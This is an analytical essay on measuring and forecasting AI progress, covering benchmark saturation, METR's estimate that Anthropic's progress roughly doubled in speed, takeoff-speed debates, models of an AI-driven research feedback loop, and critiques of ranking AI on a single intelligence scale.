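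Many people had concluded from published scores that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. On several of the benchmarks, the best models were also close to the maximum score, which hides differences between them. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, models 3 and 5 units above a test's difficulty score 95% and 99%, while the same two-unit gap on a harder test could separate scores of 27% and 73%.

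Saturation can begin well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through known weaknesses, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of those weaknesses allow it. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so success on 52% of the tasks counts as 80%. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer and harder tests such as this one.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well a model exploits known weaknesses. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find new ones in source code. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness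 and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview was therefore clearly early at exploiting known weaknesses, but perhaps not at finding new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. It got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

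Whether Astra was a jump depends on which score we use. Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so the next table also gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch in March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
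| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features, September | 99.9% | 6.9 |

In percentages, even the standard score looks like a sharp acceleration, since the record rose by 30 points in four months and then by 32 in six weeks. In log-odds, the standard score is on trend. The record had been rising by about 1.1 a month, which would have taken it to 66% by the time Astra came out. The score of 99.9% is five to six months ahead of that trend. Two earlier results are too few to establish a trend firmly, but they are enough to show how much the score depends on the harness.

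The 62.7% score is the right one for judging a jump, and ARC Prize treats it as the score to compare with other models. Earlier models might also have done better with software designed for them, and nobody can measure Astra's lead over them without giving them the same help. The 99.9% score may better describe what Astra can achieve in practice, because people can use it with good software.

The higher score is also too close to 100% to measure Astra's lead reliably. If Astra had scored 99.0% instead of 99.9%, its lead would have been about three and a half months rather than more than five.

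### The records of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results have no earlier trend to compare them with, but ECI scores do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, compared with 169 for Astra. They say Fable 5.2's score is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted.

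The line through the 13 earlier records shows how much higher.

| Model | Release (2026) | Score | Line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | 165.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |

The 13 models used to fit the trend line all fall within 2.2 points of it. Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points above it, which makes it the clearest departure from the trend since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI changed how it calculates scores shortly before the announcement, but this moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average, or less than a month of progress.

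The estimates for individual models are less certain. The 90% intervals for leading models in 2026 typically extend about three points either way, so Astra's lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which shows how hard it is to rank models near the top. They also warn that Fable 5.2 is "just one data point".

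The fall in the loss of OpenAI's models during 2026 could be another sign of faster progress. The fall began with GPT-5.3, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

### A step or a faster rate

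A model can be ahead of trend because of a one-time jump or because the rate of progress has increased. Later models stay about the same distance above the old trend line after a jump, but rise further above it if the rate has increased.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found evidence of faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate is that capabilities on well-defined tasks have improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

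The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check his argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

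Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report, so we can now make a similar comparison with public scores. The next table starts in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus held the record, and splits the period at autumn 2025.

| | February 2024 | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 | Points a year, before | Points a year, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 126.5 | 146.9 | 174 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
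| Best model from any company | 126.5 | 150.3 | 174 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's public models show the same 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found, while the industry's best score sped up by less. Anthropic was more than three points behind the leader in autumn 2025 and held the record a year later, so some of its acceleration was catching up. The first row is more useful for judging how fast one company is moving, and the second for predicting when a given ability will first exist. Each row rests on three scores, and without Fable 5.2 the case for a faster rate would be much weaker.

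The earlier period, 2023 to 2025, could also have been unusually slow, a possibility METR raises according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The ECI record gives this some support, since the best score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4.

### Whether other kinds of work show the same change

METR also warned that Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's update of 20 November, for which it tested a wider range of work. It added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

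The exponential trend continued on tasks that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The original chart already showed horizons doubling about every four months, so a continuing exponential does not by itself mean that progress has sped up again. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

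These results show that models are weaker at judgement, but not whether their judgement is improving slowly. A model that produces no useful designs scores zero, and its successor may also score zero even if its designs are much closer to being useful. A test that is too hard hides progress, as a saturated one does. METR would need results from several generations of models to find a trend.

METR's trend for checkable tasks seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, a factor equal to almost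 five months of progress at one doubling every four months. But an error that shifted every model equally would not change how far one model is ahead of another.

METR may have hired more skilled people to set the times for harder tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

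Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate progress on actual work. He uses records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is useful because it comes from work that someone needed done, but it covers only four months at one company. People may also give a model harder tasks as it improves, which could hide progress.

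The trend has probably changed for well-defined tasks, at least at the frontier, but there is no good evidence yet of a similar change in work that depends on judgement. The next few records on the ECI should show whether Fable 5.2 was an outlier, a one-time jump or part of a faster trend. The trend line from before Astra reaches about 175 in May 2027. If Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump and progress continues from there at the old rate, the record will be about 181 by then. If the record keeps rising as fast as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, it will be about 188.

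## Whether future progress will break from its trend

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will keep working the same way. People who expect a break think AI will cross a threshold beyond which progress follows a different rule, and progress before the threshold could look perfectly regular. The older arguments on both sides draw on the history of technology and on evolution. Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, and outsiders now have some evidence about this from inside one company.

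### Slightly worse versions come first

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out the case for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people are trying to build powerful AI.
2. For most things that people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to make.
3. If the worse version is almost as useful, someone will make it first, and others will compete to improve on it.
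4. So before any AI transforms the world, a slightly worse one will already have begun to change it.

Competition uses up the easy gains. If a modest investment could turn today's best system into a far better one, some company would probably have made that investment already.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be very fast. He means that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate.

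The third premise fails when a slightly worse version is nearly worthless, as with Lewis's example of an autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time. Nobody would sell such a system, so it would have little effect before the reliable version arrived. The premise has mostly held up better for language models, since companies found paying users for models that still made many mistakes.

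### Chimpanzees and the first reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sharper break. One of his arguments is that a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same design, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet humans have built nuclear power plants, while chimpanzees have not built even a simple machine. A fairly small change in a brain can therefore make an enormous difference to what a species can do, and Yudkowsky thinks the same could happen with AI.

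Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which hardly depends on technology. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore go unused for a long time. AI developers look for useful abilities directly, so they would find such changes early.

In an exchange the institute published in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for engineering either. It selected them for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he thought the AI systems of the time had only shallow generality, and that deeper generality might still arrive abruptly.

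Christiano's answer explains why the gap between the species is weak evidence about a competitive industry. It applies less well to abilities that developers want but don't know how to train, because they could still find a large improvement by chance. Part of the gap comes from culture, which humans built up over thousands of generations, so the comparison overstates the effect of the change in the brain alone.

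Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. After a thousand generations, a thousand splits dwindle to almost none if *k* is 0.99, but grow to about 21 million if *k* is 1.01. Fermi's team raised *k* slowly by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, and a small final addition made the reaction self-sustaining. AI would pass a similar point if each improvement led it to make at least as much improvement again.

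Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are probably the best historical example of a jump. He attributes the jump to the physics of nuclear reactions, which release vastly more energy per gram than chemical ones, and he sees no comparable gap in AI. But someone who had studied only the record of earlier explosives would not have seen that gap either. People needed a theory of the atom to see it, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

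Fermi's team also predicted when the reactor's chain reaction would sustain itself, by tracking how much the reactor multiplied the neutrons from an outside source. Below the threshold, it multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If AI research has a similar threshold, researchers should see AI speeding up their work more and more as they approach it.

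Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events on which they disagreed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favouring it by about two to one. Progress was faster than either man thought likely, but this doesn't show that it was discontinuous.

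### When AI does the research

If AI systems did all the research needed to improve AI software, on a fixed stock of computer chips, better software would let the same chips do more research, which would lead to even better software. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect is stronger.

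The answer depends on a number called *r*. If total research input to date, $I$, doubles, software quality, $A$, doubles $r$ times. If the speed of research is also proportional to software quality, then

$$A \propto I^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} \propto A$$

Each doubling of research input then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. That is 0.87 times as long when $r = 1.2$ and 1.15 times as long when $r = 0.8$. The next table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

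| *r* | Sixth doubling takes | First 5 doublings take | First 10 take | First 20 take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |

A small difference in *r* has a very large effect over time, but none of these paths contains a sudden jump. Even with $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last, and someone who timed the first few accurately could forecast the rest. After 7.2 years, research input is almost 13 years ahead of the original trend of one doubling a year, a lead that built up gradually.

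People might still experience the end of this path as a jump. The last five of the twenty doublings take less than six months, and software quality improves 64-fold during them. If a company released two models six months apart over that period, the public would see a very large improvement from one to the next, although the company's staff could have watched it happen week by week.

Taken literally, the equation for $r = 1.2$ gives infinite research input after 7.7 years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, says that in practice frictions usually slow such growth long before that point and turn the curve into an S. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

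Replacing human researchers with AI could bend the trend more sharply. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do a researcher's whole job, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If all the automation happened overnight, the pace of research would jump, but software quality would not, because the new researchers would need time to make discoveries.

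Automation is more likely to spread from task to task than to arrive all at once, but research could still speed up sharply near the end. If AI does half of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research can go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred times. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady rate for years and see most of the speed-up when AI takes over the last few tasks.

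### Computing power and experiment time

Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. They measure effort by the number of human researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that has grown too.

Suppose that over some period software quality doubles 1.5 times, the number of researchers doubles once, and the computing power for experiments doubles twice. Counting only researchers gives $r = 1.5$. If researchers and experiments contribute equally, the combined input has doubled 1.5 times, so $r = 1$. If the stock of chips then stops growing, better software speeds up only the researchers' half of the work. Each doubling of research input would take 1.41 times as long as the last, so progress would slow.

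Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software improvements allow proportionally more experiments on the same chips, both halves speed up and, in this example, the doubling time stays constant. The outcome therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Some large experiments can't be replaced, because researchers may have to train a very large model to learn how a method behaves in one.

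Training also takes time. If each generation of models takes three months to train, no company can go through more than four generations a year, however fast its researchers think. A company that made training four times more efficient could train an equally good model in about three weeks, or a better one in the same three months. Eth and Davidson expect such limits to slow an acceleration in AI progress without necessarily preventing it.

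### Whether the loop is strong enough today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, breaks the feedback from AI to AI research into separate effects and examines whether together they are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it differently. Some use it for any such feedback, including AI that helps programmers build the next model. Others reserve it for something much stronger, such as growth that accelerates without limit or needs no humans.

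The two economists consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. An acceleration could stop if data or computing power ran short, or if AI became much better at research without improving much at anything else. They think the evidence for each of these limits isn't overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also describe their numerical estimates as very loose, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting.

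A burst of progress can also be mistaken for a strong feedback loop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. The harvest speeds up when the robot arrives, but once it has cleared the low branches, running it for longer adds little, and the pickers need a taller robot. An AI lab could likewise make rapid gains for a few months after each new model, and someone who measured only those months would overestimate how fast progress could continue.

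Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the reactor analogy, *k* would be about 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would add only 11 to 25% to the progress people would have made anyway. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam objects that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stay on trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the industry spends about 2.5 times as much on computing hardware, gets 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and, because of better algorithms, needs only a third as much computation for the same result. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, algorithms would have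 to become 7.5 times as efficient each year to make up for it, which means improving almost twice as fast as they do now. In that case, AI could nearly double the speed of algorithmic research without producing a visible break in the trend.

The same figures cast some doubt on the idea that AI research must stall. Spending has grown quickly for a decade, and as long as it keeps growing, any speed-up from AI adds to the existing trend.

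### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Naam published his estimate in September 2026, before METR reported on its work at Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. This surprised some of the METR staff, and Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

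METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few fully independent contributions.

Genewein and colleagues' figures help explain why a doubling is surprising. If progress depends on effective computing power and hardware growth stays the same, a doubling would require algorithms to become about 34 times as efficient each year instead of three times. Anthropic may have come closer to this than outsiders would expect. Or training on tasks with checkable answers may have raised scores on Anthropic's index more than it raised general ability, a bias METR considers possible.

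Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. The answers could still be consistent with a doubling for the whole company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

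The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on how the data are analysed and which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. This is close to the industry estimate of 1.5 based on public scores, and makes it more plausible that the acceleration is smaller than Anthropic's own models suggest.

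If AI has caused most of a doubling, Naam probably underestimates the feedback loop. But a speed-up doesn't directly measure the loop's strength, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add nothing further. For acceleration to continue, each new generation of models has to speed up research by more than the last, and by enough to offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries. The rise in employees' estimates between two models is relevant evidence, but METR trusts this kind of evidence least.

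METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging this conclusion. The company could redact anything that was not public, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are understandable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for predicting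 future progress.

Even people with access to the data can disagree about whether a break has begun. Anthropic has set a threshold for faster AI research as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the company's public report understated the acceleration at the time.

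### One turning point or several

Genewein and colleagues suggest that society might go through a series of transformations, rather than the single decisive moment many discussions assume, when AI first matches human intelligence. This could happen if AI progress keeps accelerating and leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. But they stress that progress could also level off.

Part of their reasoning is that "human level" is not a sharp boundary. They define artificial general intelligence as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people on many tasks, so the first system to meet that definition will be far above human level at some things. Superintelligence, as they define it, is much further off because it would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

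Progress between the two levels could be smooth at some points and abrupt at others. Genewein and colleagues describe four possible paths: building larger versions of existing systems, finding new methods, combining AI systems into large groups, and using AI to improve AI. Building larger versions has followed fairly regular trends so far. A new method could produce a jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects, as reasoning models did on a small scale in 2024. Large groups could grow smoothly or abruptly, because a company can run as many copies of a working system as its chips allow.

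An ability can also transform society long after it first appears, because the first systems to have it may be too expensive for most uses. Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. A task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if the ability arrived in a single jump, it would reach governments and large companies years before it reached everyone else.

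## The case against asking how smart AI will become

Some critics think forecasters have been arguing over a badly framed question, for two reasons that people often conflate. First, they argue that "how smart will AI become?" has no answer because it assumes a single scale of intelligence, and no such scale exists. Second, they argue that even a sound scale would not be enough to predict what AI will do, because that also depends on who can use it, what it costs, how often it fails, what goals people give it and how institutions respond.

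Forecasters can avoid needing a scale of intelligence by asking how long a task AI can complete. The second objection still applies, because task length also leaves out cost, access and institutions.

### A question without a scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the first objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. Reduced to its steps, it is:

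1. "Smarter than humans" makes sense only if humans and machines have places on one line, as sounds do on the decibel scale.
2. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several kinds of memory, and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
3. Nobody has a measure that combines them.
4. So "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

Kelly supports the second step by pointing out that no scientific evidence ranks animals as different as parrots, octopuses and blue whales by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its mind is weaker than ours in other ways. Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence comes from the old, mistaken view that evolution progresses from fish to mammals to people. Every living species has been evolving for the same length of time, so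 none is more evolved than the others.

The third step is well supported for comparisons between people and machines. Language models differ from each other mostly along one dimension, but a person has no obvious place on it. The argument's weak point is the inference from the third step to the fourth.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies the argument that machines can't surpass human intelligence because nobody agrees on how to measure it. The paper, dated 1 April, claims to prove that machines can never become larger than humans. It notes that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and a footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size in "narrow dimensions". Because there is no agreed measure, the paper concludes that every future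 machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

Even when there are many measures and no correct one, we can compare two things as long as the measures rank them the same way. An aircraft carrier is larger than a person on any measure that anyone would use. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, so which of them is larger depends on the measure.

The satire shows that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that future AI will be like the aircraft carrier. Kelly argues separately that AI will always be like the lamp post.

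### Whether one system could be better at everything

Kelly also argues that engineers cannot optimise every feature of a design at once, so a machine that does everything will perform worse than specialised machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of artificial minds.

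Such trade-offs are real when a design has fixed resources. But a system could surpass people at every task and still lose to a specialised machine on each one. Software can also use other software. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools while it reasoned. Language models were mediocre chess players at best, but this system would play at a superhuman level because it could download a chess engine. Physical machines can't gain abilities this way, so their history is a poor guide here.

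If one system did become better at everything, it would no longer matter that, as Kelly argues, intelligence has no single measure. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), illustrates this with baseball. Running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting are separate skills, and a centre fielder needs them all. Yet every major-league centre fielder is plainly a better player than the blogger, because the professional is far better at all four.

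In general, one system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two systems' scores on task $i$, and let the weights $w_i$ be any positive numbers. Then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_i w_i b_i = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i) > 0$$

because no term in the last sum is negative and at least one is positive. People who disagree completely about the weights will still agree about which system is ahead on those tasks.

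Dominance is a very demanding condition, though. Suppose that by some date AI has a 95% chance of having overtaken people at any given task, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it has overtaken them at all of 10 tasks is 60%, and at all of 100 tasks it is 0.6%. The chances are not really independent, since a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so the probability would fall less as tasks are added. But AI achieves dominance only when it overtakes people at the last remaining task, so adding tasks can delay that date but never bring it forward.

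AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defines AGI as the point when people can no longer find anything they do better than AI. The date of AGI then depends on AI's longest-lasting weakness and on how hard people look for it. One reader commented that this point may never come, because every system will probably keep some weaknesses. Capable systems would learn to work around them, much as people turn on a light in a dark room.

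### One skill against two thousand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a reply that doesn't depend on dominance. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the book's website, they describe a brother who composes better music and a sister who writes better novels, with no obvious way to say who is smarter. But if she is better at two thousand things and he is better at one, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. They say that what matters for the future is whether AI surpasses people at skills of immense practical importance, which we can recognize without an exact scale.

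Their intuition has a precise version. Suppose an AI system leads people by at least 20 points on most skills and trails them by at most 60 on the rest. If the exceptions carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the system is certain to be ahead overall when

$$20\,(1-w) > 60\,w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < 0.25$$

So people only have to agree that the exceptions deserve less than a quarter of the total weight.

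The number of skills proves little on its own, because someone could split novel-writing into two thousand skills and count music as one. The argument depends on which skills they are. Humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every skill either. In *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum discussion, one participant bets that a chimpanzee would beat an athletic person at choosing a path through the trees. AGI Friday accepts that chimpanzees may be smarter in a few ways but argues that this no longer matters, since people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

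This argument is convincing about chimpanzees, but it replaces the question of how smart AI will become with the question of whether AI will acquire the particular abilities that give a species control over its surroundings. The second question can be asked without using the word "smart".

The comparison also depends on what counts as a person. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, so better AI often improves both sides of the comparison. Garfinkel and colleagues had earlier made a similar point as a joke, writing that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. But a person standing on an aircraft carrier adds almost nothing to its size. Similarly, if an AI system solves 90 problems out of 100 alone and 91 with a person's help,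 people with AI still beat AI alone, but only by one problem.

### The period before dominance

These replies don't cover the period when AI is far ahead of people at some important things and far behind at others. The CITP post acknowledges that this period had already begun and could last quite a while. It predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. Until the exceptions become minor, different reasonable ways of weighting abilities will give different answers, so the first objection still mostly holds.

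Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how much this matters. The opening post complains that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write Python and speak dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Another participant tried the same task on o3, and it succeeded. The same person said o3 also did much better than earlier models on the examples in a post about surprising failures of language models, published a day before o3 came out. Individual gaps can therefore close quickly. Another participant expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On that view, charting intelligence as a single line is a harmless simplification.

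Five years is a long time for a government or a company, even if it is very short on a chart that runs from insects to Einstein. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times in five years, growing about 33,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have transformative effects long before it matches people on every dimension. If they are right, "how smart is it?" will have no clear answer during the years when people most need to make decisions about AI.

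### What an answer would leave out

The second objection applies even if someone has found a good scale. It rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and it belongs to the AI system. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people let the system do. Narayanan and Kapoor offer these two concepts in place of "intelligence", a slippery word that they say has clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

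They find both in a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The system he imagines can prove unsolved theorems, which is a capability. It can also order materials and direct experiments, which would require someone to give it money and a laboratory.

Put together from several writers, the argument is:

1. AI has most of its effects when people use it, not when developers build it.
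2. What a system does in use depends partly on its abilities, and partly on its permissions, its price, the cost of its mistakes and the aims of the people who run it.
3. Those other conditions differ between industries and countries, and they can change while the system's abilities stay the same.
4. So even a perfect forecast of ability would not be a forecast of effects.

The same success rate can be valuable in one job and harmful in another just because mistakes do more damage in the second. Suppose a system handles 95% of errands correctly, and each success saves its user 20 minutes. If the errands are emails and a bad draft wastes two minutes, the system saves about 19 minutes per errand on average. If they are travel bookings and a wrong one takes ten hours to fix, the system loses an average of 11 minutes per errand. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025, nobody had released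 a useful agent for booking travel, though people find the task trivial.

Permission can matter even more. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't, however capable the system is. Kelly adds that some limits come from nature. Cells take time to grow, and he thinks even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. That is probably too strong, since they might find something in old data that others had missed, but thinking alone can't replace new experiments.

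### Services and institutions

Asking how smart AI will become also suggests that AI will be a single mind that gets smarter. Drexler (2019) questions this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and thinks people should look instead at how researchers produce AI systems, what the systems do and what they make possible. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, developers automate human tasks one by one and may eventually automate nearly all of them. Together the services would be as general as any AGI. But as he said in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, a base of technology is not itself an agent, and agents would be one kind of product among many.

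If AI develops this way, asking how smart it is would be like asking how strong industry is. A person could measure one crane's strength or add up the output of all the factories, but neither figure would be the strength of industry, because industry is not a single thing with one strength.

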